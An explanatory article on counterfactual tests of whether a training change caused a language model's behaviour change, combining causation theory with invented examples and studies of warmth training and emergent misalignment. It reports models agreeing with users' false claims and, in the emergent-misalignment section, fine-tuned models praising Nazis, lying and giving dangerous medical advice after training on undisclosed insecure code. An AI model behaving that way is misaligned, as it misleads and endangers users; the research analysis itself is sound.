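# Counterfactual tests of whether a training change caused a change in a model's behaviour

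## What does it mean to say that a training change caused a change in behaviour?

A counterfactual test of a training change is a way to find out whether a model would have behaved differently if its developer had not made the change. The change being tested is a *training intervention*, a deliberate change to how a developer trains a model, such as new data, a new reward or an added stage. Developers and auditors use these tests when a new version of a language model does something the old version did not, or does it more often, such as flattering users or refusing harmless requests. Comparing the two versions seldom settles whether the intervention was the cause, because new versions usually differ from old ones in several ways at once, and even two models made from the same recipe differ somewhat.

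### Stages, runs and seeds

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Those probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts in stages. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages for a model with 16 billion parameters, whose developers published its weights, data mixtures and code. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token over 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science. It then trained on about 100 billion tokens with a larger share of science and reasoning, and after that on long documents. The result was a base model, which was good at continuing text but was not yet an assistant.

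Three more stages of training made it one. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate about 2.9 million example responses. Preference training used 150,000 pairs of responses, one better than the other, and raised the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own responses, a reward function scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. Liu and colleagues rewarded the model for following explicit instructions; another developer might reward brevity or a friendly tone. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the same sequence for a different family of open models.

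A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during training, and comparing checkpoints shows when a behaviour changed. For example, after the first part of the long-document round, the Instella model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had dropped from 77.1 to 62.8. Something in that round caused the drop, but the documents, their length and several settings had all changed together, so comparing the two checkpoints cannot show which change was responsible. Liu and colleagues then tried four data mixtures for the next part, each starting from the same checkpoint, and got scores from 64.5 to 81.5. This is much more direct evidence that the data affected the score.

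A *training run* is one complete execution of a training procedure, and it produces one model. Random numbers set the model's initial weights and the order of its training data, and the *seed* is the number that fixes those random choices. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five small model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Overall accuracy was mostly similar across seeds, with two outliers among the fifty runs. Agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice questions was only moderate, settling at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two runs can therefore have similar scores but get different questions right.

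A released model is often a blend of several training runs or a pick from among them, which makes it slightly unrepresentative of the runs its recipe would produce. After pretraining, Liu and colleagues averaged the weights of three runs on slightly different data. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) in supervised fine-tuning before choosing a checkpoint.

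Behaviour also varies from prompt to prompt, and even between two answers to the same prompt, because models commonly choose their tokens partly at random. A single flattering reply is therefore weak evidence. Researchers instead give every model the same set of prompts and measure its *behaviour rate*, the share of those prompts on which it shows the behaviour. Keeping the prompts fixed ensures that a change in the questions is not mistaken for a change in the model. However, a significant difference in flattery rates on these prompts may not hold over the wider population of similar prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws this distinction for accuracy, noting that two models may differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly over the wider population of similar questions.

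### An invented example

Suppose a company adds a reward for warmth to the reinforcement learning stage of its chatbot. It then tests the old and new releases on the same 1,000 prompts, each containing a false claim by the user. The old release agrees with the user on 40 of them and the new one on 130, so the behaviour rate has risen from 4% to 13%. But the new release also has different fine-tuning data and a different system prompt (the instructions a developer places before every conversation).

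To isolate the effect of the reward, the team trains ten seeds with it and ten without it, keeping everything else the same. All twenty models get the new fine-tuning data and the new system prompt. The team counts a model as showing the behaviour if it agrees with more than 10% of the false claims. Nine of the ten models trained with the reward show the behaviour, as do three of the ten trained without it.

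The 13% is a share of one model's answers, while "nine in ten" is a share of models. The team also chose the 10% line. Models at 9.9% and 10.1% are practically alike but are counted differently, so a different line could give different counts from the same twenty models.

A real experiment comes close to this one. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the chatbot's replies in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. When users stated a false belief along with their question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Any fine-tuning might have raised the error rate, so the researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged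 from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. The cold models are a *matched control*, meaning models trained in the same way except for the one feature whose effect is in question, and the comparison is good evidence that the warmth mattered. However, the experiment changed the fine-tuning data and did not use a warmth reward.

### Four claims

Someone who looks at the invented company's numbers could assert any of the following:

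1. The two releases differ in how often they agree with false claims.
2. The warmth reward raises the probability of the behaviour across training runs.
3. The warmth reward caused the behaviour in the model that the company released.
4. Particular training examples caused it.

The releases almost certainly differ. If the 1,000 prompts are a random sample of such prompts, the standard error of the nine-point gap is only about 1.2 points. But this doesn't show that the reward caused the gap. The system prompt, which isn't part of training, is a serious alternative explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues gave two unmodified models a system prompt that asked for warmth, and the error rate when users stated false beliefs rose by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in the other. The company can easily check this explanation by running the new model with the old system prompt. Checking the effect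 of the fine-tuning data takes more work because the company would have to train the model again.

The twenty additional runs test whether the reward raises the probability of the behaviour. They all share the same data and system prompt, so neither can explain a difference between the groups, though chance still could. Twelve of the twenty models show the behaviour, and if the reward made no difference, nine or more of those twelve would fall in the reward group about 1% of the time. So the evidence is fairly strong, for so few runs, that the reward has an *average effect*, meaning a difference in the probability or rate of a behaviour, averaged over runs. This finding is specific to the training recipe used here, and a reward half as strong, or the old fine-tuning data, might give different counts.

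The model the company released was trained with the reward and shows the behaviour, at 13%. But three of the ten models trained without the reward also show the behaviour, so the released model might have passed 10% anyway. If the reward raises the probability of the behaviour at all, it must make the difference in some runs, but we can't tell which runs from the counts for the two groups. A reward could also cause the behaviour in one particular model while having no average effect, if it produces the behaviour in some runs and prevents it in just as many others.

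### General and singular questions

Philosophers distinguish *singular* (or token) causation from *general* (or type) causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts the singular claim "The drought caused the famine", which concerns one drought and one famine, with the general claim "Drowsy driving causes crashes", which concerns no drive in particular. Similarly, "Warmth rewards make models agree with falsehoods" is a general claim, while "This warmth reward made this model agree with falsehoods" is a *singular causal claim*. Philosophers disagree about how the two kinds are related, and some hold that general claims merely generalise over singular ones.

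Courts have to deal with both general and singular causal claims. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court found the general claim unproven for daily doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg and left it open for 80 mg. In the two test cases, it found that the plaintiffs had not established the singular claim. Dawid and Musio call one of these patients Juanita and sort the questions one might ask about her into four types. Each type has a counterpart in the invented example.

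| Type of question | The patient | The warmth reward |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | She has started on Lipitor. Will she develop diabetes? | A run with the reward is under way. Will the model show the behaviour? |
| Backcasting | She has diabetes. Did she take Lipitor? | A model shows the behaviour. Did its developer reward warmth? |
| Decision | Should she take Lipitor? | Should the team add the reward? |
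| Attribution | She took Lipitor and has diabetes. Was it because of the Lipitor? | The model had the reward and shows the behaviour. Was it because of the reward? |

Forecasting, backcasting and decision all concern an event that the person asking has not observed, and data on similar cases can in principle give its probability. Attribution differs because both events are already known, and the question is whether one caused the other. No further observation of the same patient, or of the same model, shows that directly. On one common reading, the lawyers' "but for" test, the answer depends on what would have happened without the drug or the reward.

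Dawid and Musio class decision questions as questions about the *effects of causes* and attribution questions as questions about the *causes of effects*. The distinction goes back to John Stuart Mill, who remarked in 1843 that the effects of causes are much easier to study. His remark has gone largely unheeded, according to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013). Experiments are designed to find the effects of causes. An expert witness who has only experimental evidence can testify about groups, but *The Probability of Causation* (2017) calls the bearing of that testimony on any one case indirect at best. Attribution is easier in training than in medicine, because a developer can train again without the reward, while a patient cannot go back and decline the drug. But the retrained model is a different model, and it can stand in for the original only if the two have enough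 in common.

A question about a single case can look forward as well as back, so *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) warns against equating "singular" with "looking back" and "general" with "looking forward". For example, a doctor may predict how one patient will respond to a treatment. A team also looks forward at a single case when it asks, before training starts, whether the reward will push one planned run over the 10% line.

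Attribution questions also need a stated alternative. Dawid and Musio ask whether Juanita's diabetes came from taking 80 mg *rather than 40 mg*, or from taking it for three years *rather than two*, and each question requires imagining a different scenario. "The warmth reward caused the behaviour" also leaves the alternative unstated. The alternative might be no reward, a weaker reward for warmth, or a reward for something else, and the answer may depend on which is meant. The company's twenty runs test only the comparison with no warmth reward.

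The claim about particular training examples needs another kind of evidence, because none of the twenty runs leaves any single example out. Liu and colleagues came closer to this by varying the training data. They trained the same partly fine-tuned model on 512,000 further examples, picked from one pool either at random or by a search aimed at the model's known mistakes. The model trained on the targeted examples scored 1.5 points higher on average and 4.8 points higher on a test of instruction following. This gain can be credited to the way the examples were chosen, but the comparison doesn't show which examples produced it.

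The reward and the fine-tuning examples can both be causes of the same change. Suppose the fine-tuning data contained conversations in which the assistant gives way to a mistaken user, and the warmth reward then amplified the habit. Removing either might have kept the released model under 10%, in which case both caused the change. Claims about data can also be general or singular. "Conversations like these make models more agreeable" is a general claim about training runs, and a team could test it the same way it tested the reward. "These conversations made this model agree" is about one model. It is hard to test for the same reason as the singular claim about the reward, but with millions of candidate causes instead of one.

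## What do counterfactual and probability-raising accounts count as a cause?

The "but for" test makes a singular causal claim depend on a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Nobody has observed the company's released model trained without the warmth reward, so an auditor who applies the test needs to know what would make a counterfactual about that model true. The philosopher David Lewis gave the most influential answer and built a definition of causation on it.

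David Hume wrote in 1748 that a cause is an object regularly followed by another, and added, as if it were the same idea, that without the cause the effect would never have existed. The two ideas are different, and most later philosophers developed the first. But regularities also connect things that don't cause each other. When air pressure drops, a barometer falls and a storm follows, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, instead developed Hume's second idea.

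### Possible worlds

Lewis's account uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things might have been. One world is closer to ours than another if it resembles ours more overall. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if some world where A and C both hold is closer to ours than any world where A holds and C doesn't. It is also trivially true if A is impossible.

Someone might claim that the company's model would have stayed under 10% if the team had not used the warmth reward. In some possible worlds, the team leaves out the reward, changes nothing else, and gets a model that agrees with 8% of the false claims. In others, the team replaces the reward with a large set of flattering conversations and gets a model that agrees with 15%. Those other worlds don't make the counterfactual claim false, because they depart further from what the team actually did.

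Lewis deliberately left the weighing of similarities somewhat vague, and he accepted that this makes causal claims somewhat vague too. He gave a lot of weight to a long stretch of exactly matching history and to the laws of nature, but held that a small local violation of those laws, a "small miracle", can be worth accepting to keep the past as it was. The closest worlds without the reward therefore match ours until just before the reward enters, and Lewis excludes reasoning backwards from its absence to some earlier difference that would explain it. The closest a developer can get to such a world is a *same-seed twin*, a second run identical to the first, including its random choices, until the training intervention enters.

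### Lewis's two definitions

In 1973 Lewis defined an event *e* as causally dependent on a distinct event *c* if *e* would occur if *c* occurred, and would not occur if *c* did not. When both events have actually happened, the first conditional is automatically true, because the closest world in which *c* occurs is our own. Causal dependence then requires only the but-for condition, that *e* would not have occurred if *c* had not.

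A cause and its effect have to be distinct events, meaning that neither is part of the other or implies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of writing "Larry", which nobody can do without writing "rr", although writing "rr" doesn't cause it. Likewise, agreeing with 130 of the 1,000 false claims doesn't cause the company's model to be over the 10% line, because agreeing with that many is the same thing as being over the line.

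For Lewis, *c* is a cause of *e* if a chain of dependences links *c* to *e*. This makes causation slightly broader than dependence, since *c* can be a cause even when a backup would have produced *e* without it. Lewis was defining *a* cause and had nothing to say about how people pick out *the* cause. On his definition, even the decision to train a chatbot at all may be a cause of the behaviour. A developer who says that the reward was "responsible" is usually selecting among the causes, perhaps because the reward was new or is easy to remove.

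The 1973 definition applies to particular events, and Lewis pointed out that general claims are hard to translate into it. "Warmth rewards cause flattery" could mean that some warmth reward has caused some flattery, that every case of flattery has a warmth reward among its causes, or that every warmth reward causes some flattery. The company's experiment supports a claim about probability, which is not exactly any of these.

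Lewis also limited the definition to a deterministic world, where the laws and the state of things at one time leave only one possible future. The encyclopedia's entry shows why with a bomb wired to a Geiger counter beside a radioactive source. The bomb explodes if the counter registers enough clicks within ten minutes, and a dial sets how many are enough. The dial is at a setting that makes an explosion very unlikely. Someone turns it to a setting that makes an explosion more likely, and the bomb goes off. Turning the dial was surely a cause of the explosion, but it isn't true that the bomb wouldn't have exploded otherwise, only that an explosion would have been very unlikely.

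Lewis's *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986) therefore gives a second definition. For distinct events *c* and *e* that both occurred, *e* depends causally on *c* if the chance of *e* would have been much lower had *c* not occurred. Both the actual and the counterfactual chance are taken just after the time of *c*. The but-for condition is the special case in which the chance falls from 1 to 0. The actual chance need not be high. For example, in Lewis's version of the bomb case, the bomb has a randomizer. However low you set the chance of an explosion, you cause the explosion if the bomb goes off, because an explosion would have been much less likely still if you hadn't set up the bomb.

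"Much less" means smaller by a large factor. Lewis treats drops from 100% to 10%, from 10% to 1% and from 1% to 0.1% as equally good cases. He gives no minimum factor, which matters for common behaviours. If the company's counts of nine in ten and three in ten are close to the true chances, the reward tripled the chance of the behaviour, and it's unclear whether tripling is enough. No reward could have raised the chance tenfold, because it is about three in ten without the reward.

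Some philosophers think that raising the chance of an effect is not enough to cause it. Suppose the chance of *e* was 88% with *c* and would have been 3% without it. On their view, *c* is only probably a cause, since there is a 97% probability that *e* would not have happened without *c* and a 3% probability that it would have happened anyway. Lewis replies that they are assuming a hidden fact about whether *e* would have happened without *c*. If *e* is genuinely chancy, the past and the laws settle only that *e* would have had a 3% chance without *c*, and he sees no good reason to believe in any further fact. But he grants that the objection is right about "counterfeit chance", where details too small to discover settle the outcome in advance.

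A seeded training run is much more like counterfeit chance than like radioactive decay. A computer derives its "random" numbers from the seed by a fixed rule, so the same seed, code and data should produce the same model, apart from small differences in how the hardware orders its arithmetic. If those differences don't matter, whether the company's released model would have passed 10% without the reward has a definite answer. By Lewis's reasoning, the 1973 definition is then the right one for that model. The chances of nine in ten and three in ten describe the recipe, and give some but not conclusive evidence about the released model.

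### Comparing conditional probabilities

Other philosophers tried to define causes by probabilities alone. The simplest proposal is that C causes E if P(E | C) > P(E | not C), where P(E | C) is the probability of E given C. By this definition, smoking can cause lung cancer even though many smokers never get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes two problems. The inequality is symmetric, so if C raises the probability of E, E raises the probability of C. It also holds between the falling barometer and the storm, although the barometer doesn't cause the storm.

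This can badly mislead a developer. Suppose a company has records of 100 past training runs. New fine-tuning data went into 50 of them, and the team used the warmth reward in 40 of those 50 but in only 10 of the other 50. The behaviour appears in 80% of the runs with the new data and 20% of the runs without it, whether or not the team used the reward.

| Data | Reward | Runs | Runs showing the behaviour |
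|---|---|---|---|
| New | Yes | 40 | 32 |
| New | No | 10 | 8 |
| Old | Yes | 10 | 2 |
| Old | No | 40 | 8 |

The behaviour appears in 34 of the 50 runs with the reward and 16 of the 50 without it, so its conditional probability is 0.68 with the reward and 0.32 without. In this sense the reward more than doubles the probability of the behaviour, but it has no effect and only tends to accompany the new data. If the team had instead decided by coin flip which runs got the reward, half the runs in each group would have the new data, on average, and the probability of the behaviour would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 with or without the reward.

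The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability after an intervention as P(E | do(C)), to distinguish it from P(E | C). Observing that a run used the reward is evidence that it also used the new data. If a coin flip decides whether a run uses the reward, the reward is no longer evidence about the data. A developer who removed the reward because of the gap between 0.68 and 0.32 would find the behaviour as common as before.

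Hans Reichenbach (in 1956) and Patrick Suppes (in 1970) added two conditions to the inequality to exclude such cases. The cause must come before the effect, and no event at the time of the cause or earlier may *screen off* one from the other. In the example, the new data screens off the reward from the behaviour, because the reward makes no difference to the probability of the behaviour among runs with the new data or among runs with the old data. So the reward doesn't count as a cause on the Reichenbach–Suppes definition, provided that someone recorded which data each run used.

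A shared cause can also hide a real effect. In the encyclopedia's hypothetical example, smokers mostly live in the country, and city air causes lung cancer even more strongly than smoking does. Smokers might then get less lung cancer than non-smokers overall, although smoking raises the risk in both places. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A harmful reward could similarly look harmless if the team had mostly used it with data that made the behaviour rare.

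Nancy Cartwright responded in 1979 that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background context, where a context fixes the effect's other causes except those that the cause itself produces. If smoking causes cancer only by putting tar in the lungs, then among people with equally tarry lungs, smokers are no more likely to get cancer than non-smokers. Similarly, a developer who compared only models with equally warm replies might hold fixed the factor through which the reward acts. Deciding what to hold fixed therefore requires some prior causal knowledge, so Cartwright's account doesn't define causation in terms of probability alone.

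John Dupré objected that the "every context" requirement is too strict. If a rare gene made smoking protective for the few people who had it, most of us would still say that smoking causes cancer. He proposed that a cause need only raise the probability of its effect on average across contexts, weighted by how common each context is. A randomised trial estimates this average. The company's twenty runs also estimate it, but for one data set and a range of seeds. Ellery Eells preferred to call a factor that helps in some contexts and hinders in others a "mixed" cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as mainly a disagreement about how to use the word "cause". The difference matters in practice to a developer because a reward with a small average effect might have a large effect with a particular data set.

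Lewis also objected to using conditional probabilities because P(E | not C) has the probability of "not C" as its denominator, so it is undefined when that probability is zero. If a company has used the warmth reward in every training run, and would never have done otherwise, the conditional probability of the behaviour without the reward is undefined. The company can still ask what would happen without the reward, and find out by training some models without it.

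### Structural causal models

Lewis's worlds don't come with a method of calculation, and Pearl's *structural causal models* do. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, set out Pearl's definitions. A model has background variables U, whose values come from outside it, and other variables V, whose values the model determines. Each variable in V has an equation

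V<sub>i</sub> := f<sub>i</sub>(PA<sub>i</sub>, U<sub>i</sub>),

where PA<sub>i</sub> stands for its direct causes in V and U<sub>i</sub> for the background variables that affect it. The sign := shows that the right side produces the left and not the reverse. Once the background values are given, the equations settle everything else. If the background values are uncertain, a probability distribution over them gives a probability for every other variable.

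The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. If the gas is connected, the gas level equals the knob setting, from 0 to 3. If someone presses the igniter, the flame equals the gas level, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Suppose the knob is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. To find out what a low flame would have done, we replace the flame's equation with "Flame = 1" and solve the other equations again. The meat comes out rare, and the gas level stays at 3.

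The *do-operator*, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x. An *interventional counterfactual* supposes a change of this kind, which sets one variable directly and leaves everything before it as it was. The replacement plays the same role as Lewis's small miracle, but it requires no judgement of overall similarity, because the equations and the intervention determine the answer. Choosing the variables and the equations still leaves room for judgement.

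Pearl answers questions about what would have happened in an actual case in three steps:

1. Abduction: use what happened to work out the background values, or their probabilities.
2. Action: replace the equation for the variable in question.
3. Prediction: solve the new equations with the background values from step 1.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example with X := U<sub>X</sub>, Y := X + U<sub>Y</sub> and Z := X + Y + U<sub>Z</sub>, where each background variable has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and want to know what Z would have been if Y had been 3. Abduction gives U<sub>X</sub> = 1, U<sub>Y</sub> = 1 and U<sub>Z</sub> = −1. Action sets Y to 3. Prediction then gives Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, with no uncertainty left.

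Among cases where Y happens to be 3, the average of Z is 4.5, because a high Y is a sign of a high X. If someone instead sets Y to 3 in a fresh case, the average of Z is 3, with a variance of 2. This average equals the counterfactual answer only because of the numbers in this example. The counterfactual answer has no variance because it uses the known background values of this particular case.

### A model of training

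In a simple structural model of training, the data D, the reward R and the seed S produce the weights W, and the weights and a prompt Q produce an output O:

W := f(D, R, S)

O := g(W, Q, N)

N stands for the random numbers the computer uses to choose tokens. The function f is the entire training procedure, and g is running the finished model. In the 100 past runs, R also depended on D, because the team tended to use the reward with the new data. The operation do(R = 0) removes both the reward and that dependence.

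To find out what the released model would have been like without the reward, the company can take the same three steps. For abduction, it looks up the seed in its records. For action, it sets R to 0 and changes nothing else. For prediction, it has to train the model again, because nobody can work out f(D, 0, S) on paper. If the company has lost the seed, it can train many models without the reward, but it can't tell which of them is the counterpart of the released one.

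A company can avoid retraining if it is willing to assume more about f. Suppose a model's behaviour rate, in percentage points, followed the invented equation

B := 4.5 + 4D + 5R + U,

where D is 1 for the new data and 0 for the old, R is 1 with the reward and 0 without it, and U is the contribution of the seed, which averages zero. The released model had D = 1, R = 1 and B = 13, so abduction gives U = −0.5. Without the reward its rate would have been 4.5 + 4 − 0.5 = 8%, which is under the company's line. The average over all seeds is slightly different, at 8.5%.

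The answer of 8% depends on the seed contributing −0.5 whether or not the reward is present. A seed might instead promote the behaviour when there is a reward and suppress it when there isn't. The equation would then need two seed terms, one for training with the reward and one for training without, and the released model reveals only the first. The released model's 13% may then be little help in predicting its counterpart's behaviour. Whether seeds act consistently is an empirical question about neural networks that we can't answer with algebra alone.

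### Chances over runs and chances over replies

The model of training has two sources of randomness, the seed S and the token choices N, so it involves two kinds of probability. The probability that a run yields a model with the trait, here a behaviour rate above 10%, is taken over seeds with the recipe fixed. The probability that a given model shows the behaviour on one prompt is taken over token choices with the weights and the prompt fixed. If the developer always takes the most probable token, this second probability is either 0 or 1 for any prompt, and a behaviour rate of 13% means that the model always agrees on the same 13% of the prompts.

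Two recipes can give the same chance of an agreeing reply but very different chances of producing a model with the trait. One recipe might produce models that all agree with 13% of false claims, while with another, 13% of the models agree with every false claim and the rest agree with none. An auditor who trained 100 models with either recipe and took a single reply from each would expect about 13 agreeing replies. But every model from the first recipe has the trait, compared with only 13 in 100 from the second. A user of one of those 13 would also be much worse off, because the model would agree with all of their false claims rather than 13% of them.

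Whether the reward counts as a cause can depend on which chance one uses. If U in the invented equation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, about 89% of runs with the new data and the reward pass the 10% line, against about 30% without the reward. The reward therefore about triples the chance of the trait. It has a smaller effect on the chance of a single reply in which the released model agreed with a user. Lewis's definition compares the chances just after the team added the reward, before the seed had any effect, so the chance of that reply is an average over seeds. For a typical prompt, it is 13.5% with the reward and 8.5% without it, a factor of 1.6. Someone who required at least a doubling would conclude that the reward caused the trait but not the reply.

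### What the tests assume

Lewis's definitions and Pearl's three steps give clear answers only under certain conditions, and real training often strains them.

A counterfactual claim needs *a definite alternative*. Lewis discusses the claim that an economic depression caused a wave of bankruptcies. It's hard to say what would have happened without the entire depression, partly because it led to the creation of some of the bankrupt firms. It's much easier to say that a given bankruptcy would not have happened without some particular event in the depression. "Without reinforcement learning" is vague in the same way as "without the depression". In a structural model, do(R = 0) is meaningful only if the equations specify what training with R = 0 involves.

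Pearl's method also assumes *independent mechanisms*, meaning that one can replace the equation for one variable without changing the others. If a team drops the warmth reward, training may become less stable, and the team may lower the learning rate to compensate. The new model's training then differs from the old model's in two ways, and comparing the models measures the joint effect of both changes.

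A claim about probability must refer to a well-defined chance. For training runs, this means fixing the recipe and saying how the seeds vary. It also means saying whether the chance applies to a single run or to the released model, because a company that trains several models and releases the most agreeable one is more likely to release a model that flatters users than any single run is to produce one.

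The but-for test also assumes that there are *no backup causes*. If the new fine-tuning data would have pushed the released model over 10% even without the warmth reward, removing the reward leaves the trait in place, however much the reward contributed to it.

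## What must the comparison model share with the changed one?

A causal claim about a training change needs to state what the change is being compared with. If the change added data, the developer can train the comparison model without that data, with other data in its place, or with data that teaches the reverse. The choice often affects the conclusion about whether the change caused the behaviour.

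### Deleting, replacing and reversing

Suppose the invented company's new fine-tuning set has 50,000 examples, and in 5,000 of them the assistant gives in to a mistaken user. Training goes through the set once in batches of 50, so it takes 1,000 steps, each adjusting the weights once. The resulting models agree with 13.5% of false claims, averaged over seeds. The table shows invented results for four ways to train without those 5,000 examples.

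| In place of the 5,000 conversations | Steps | Behaviour rate | Causal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 10% | What did adding the conversations do, including the extra training? |
| Repeats of other examples in the set | 1,000 | 10.5% | What did they do compared with more of the same data? |
| Conversations in which the user makes no mistake | 1,000 | 9.5% | What did they do compared with ordinary conversation? |
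| The same user messages, with replies that correct the mistake | 1,000 | 4% | What difference did it make that the assistant gave way rather than correcting the user? |

The conversations therefore raised the rate by 3.5, 3, 4 or 9.5 points, depending on the comparison, and all four figures are correct. The last is the largest because the corrective replies themselves lower the rate, to 5.5 points below what ordinary conversation gives. Quoting 9.5 points as the harm done by the conversations would include the benefit of corrective replies that the company never used. Ibrahim and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with their cold-style models, but they also compared both styles with the original models.

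The number of steps matters because a model that trains for fewer steps usually stays closer to its starting point. Most training schedules also lower the learning rate during a run, so cutting 100 steps can change how strongly the model learns from each remaining example. Repeating other examples keeps the count at 1,000 steps, but the model then sees each of the remaining 45,000 examples 1.11 times on average, which slightly increases their influence.

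A team deciding whether to drop the conversations should use a comparison model trained on the data it would use instead. A researcher who wants to know whether the assistant's replies caused the change, rather than the topics or the users' messages, needs the comparison in the last row, where only the replies differ.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a trade-off in how large an edit to make to pretraining data. Changing a few tokens tests a precise hypothesis but may be too small an edit to have any effect. For example, Stella Biderman and colleagues swapped masculine and feminine pronouns late in pretraining to study gender bias. Removing whole documents is more likely to change the model, but it also changes the frequency of many unrelated words and the subjects covered. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues removed 30% of a pretraining set to take out the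 documents relevant to some factual questions, so a model trained on the rest differs from the original in much more than its exposure to those facts.

### One version of the treatment

Statisticians require a treatment to have only one version. This condition is part of what Donald Rubin named the *stable unit treatment value assumption* in 1980. Write Y(1) for a model's behaviour rate with the change and Y(0) for its rate without it. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0), which is a definite number only if both terms are. In the example, Y(0) could be 10, 10.5, 9.5 or 4. A similar problem arises in medicine when someone asks how much longer a patient would live at a lower weight. The patient could lose the weight through exercise, surgery or illness, which have very different effects on survival. Having several versions is not a problem if they all lead to the same outcome, but someone has to check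 this.

The treated models can also receive different versions of the treatment. Suppose the company's engineers corrected an error in the reward code after five of the ten runs with the warmth reward. The ten runs then used two different rewards, and their average may not describe the results of either.

A *bundled change* may have a single well-defined version, but it consists of several changes that always occur together, like the new data and the new reward in the company's release. To separate their effects, the team can train all four combinations: neither change, the data alone, the reward alone, and both. Suppose the average rates are 4.5%, 8.5%, 5% and 13.5%, respectively. The reward then adds 0.5 percentage points with the old data and 5 with the new data, so the size of its effect depends on which data is used.

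Five bundled changes can be combined in 32 ways, which is usually too many to train a model for each. A team can instead train five additional models, each with one change removed from the full bundle, or more if it repeats each over several seeds. Comparing each with the full-bundle model shows what the removed change does when the other four are present, but not what it would do alone.

### Controls for emergent misalignment

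In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code, without telling the user it was insecure. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. It has at least three possible explanations. The most natural is that the insecure code caused it. But any further training on code might have weakened the model's earlier safety training, or the insecure code might have been enough by itself, whatever the user had asked for.

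The researchers made two control data sets to test these explanations. In the "secure" set, the assistant answers coding requests with secure code. In the "educational" set, the assistant gives the same insecure code as in the original set, but the user asks for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reused all three sets, each with about 6,000 examples, on GPT-4o and the later GPT-4.1.

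Neither control set made models broadly misaligned on ordinary questions. The result for the secure set is evidence that training on code is not enough to cause broad misalignment, and the result for the educational set is evidence that insecure code does not cause it in every context. Betley and colleagues suggested that the implied intention makes the difference, since giving insecure code to someone who asked for it needn't imply malice.

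*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational set write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original set. They learned the narrow task without the broad misbehaviour, at least on ordinary prompts. The educational result would mean little if they had failed to learn from their data.

The secure control may match the insecure set less closely than Dubiński and colleagues report. They say it answers the same user requests, but Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), who collected the data sets for a benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found that the two share less than 5% of their prompts. If so, the comparison can't rule out that the particular requests in the insecure set contributed. The educational set partly addresses this, because it adds an explanation to the requests and keeps the replies.

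The educational control's result also depended on the test prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven seeds of GPT-4.1 on each control set and asked every model eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. The educational models gave almost no misaligned answers. When the same questions were placed inside a request for class materials, resembling the training data, 7.1% of the educational models' answers were misaligned. The models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt, so the classroom wording alone doesn't explain the difference. In GPT-4o, the educational models gave only 0.3% misaligned answers to the classroom prompts. The original conclusion should therefore be narrowed to say that asking for the insecure code prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but in GPT-4.1 some misalignment remained in contexts like the training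 data.

Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows that supposedly neutral replacement data can itself change a model's behaviour. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 no more than about 2%, although both become broadly misaligned when trained on insecure code alone. The helpful conversations most likely suppressed the misalignment, but someone who used them to replace a tenth of the insecure examples might conclude that those examples had caused nearly all of it.

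### The same prompts, sampling and grader

The two models in a comparison must also take the same test. Dubiński and colleagues gave their mixed-data models a system prompt asking for answers formatted as a Python string. With this prompt, 22.3% of the answers from GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code were misaligned, compared with less than 0.4% without it. An auditor who used the prompt on only one of the two models could therefore find a gap of more than 20 percentage points even if the models were identical.

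Giving both models the same prompts doesn't ensure that the prompts can detect the effect. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on the insecure code. The models' average rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions was 0.00, but they differed noticeably from their original versions on a separate set of questions about discrimination.

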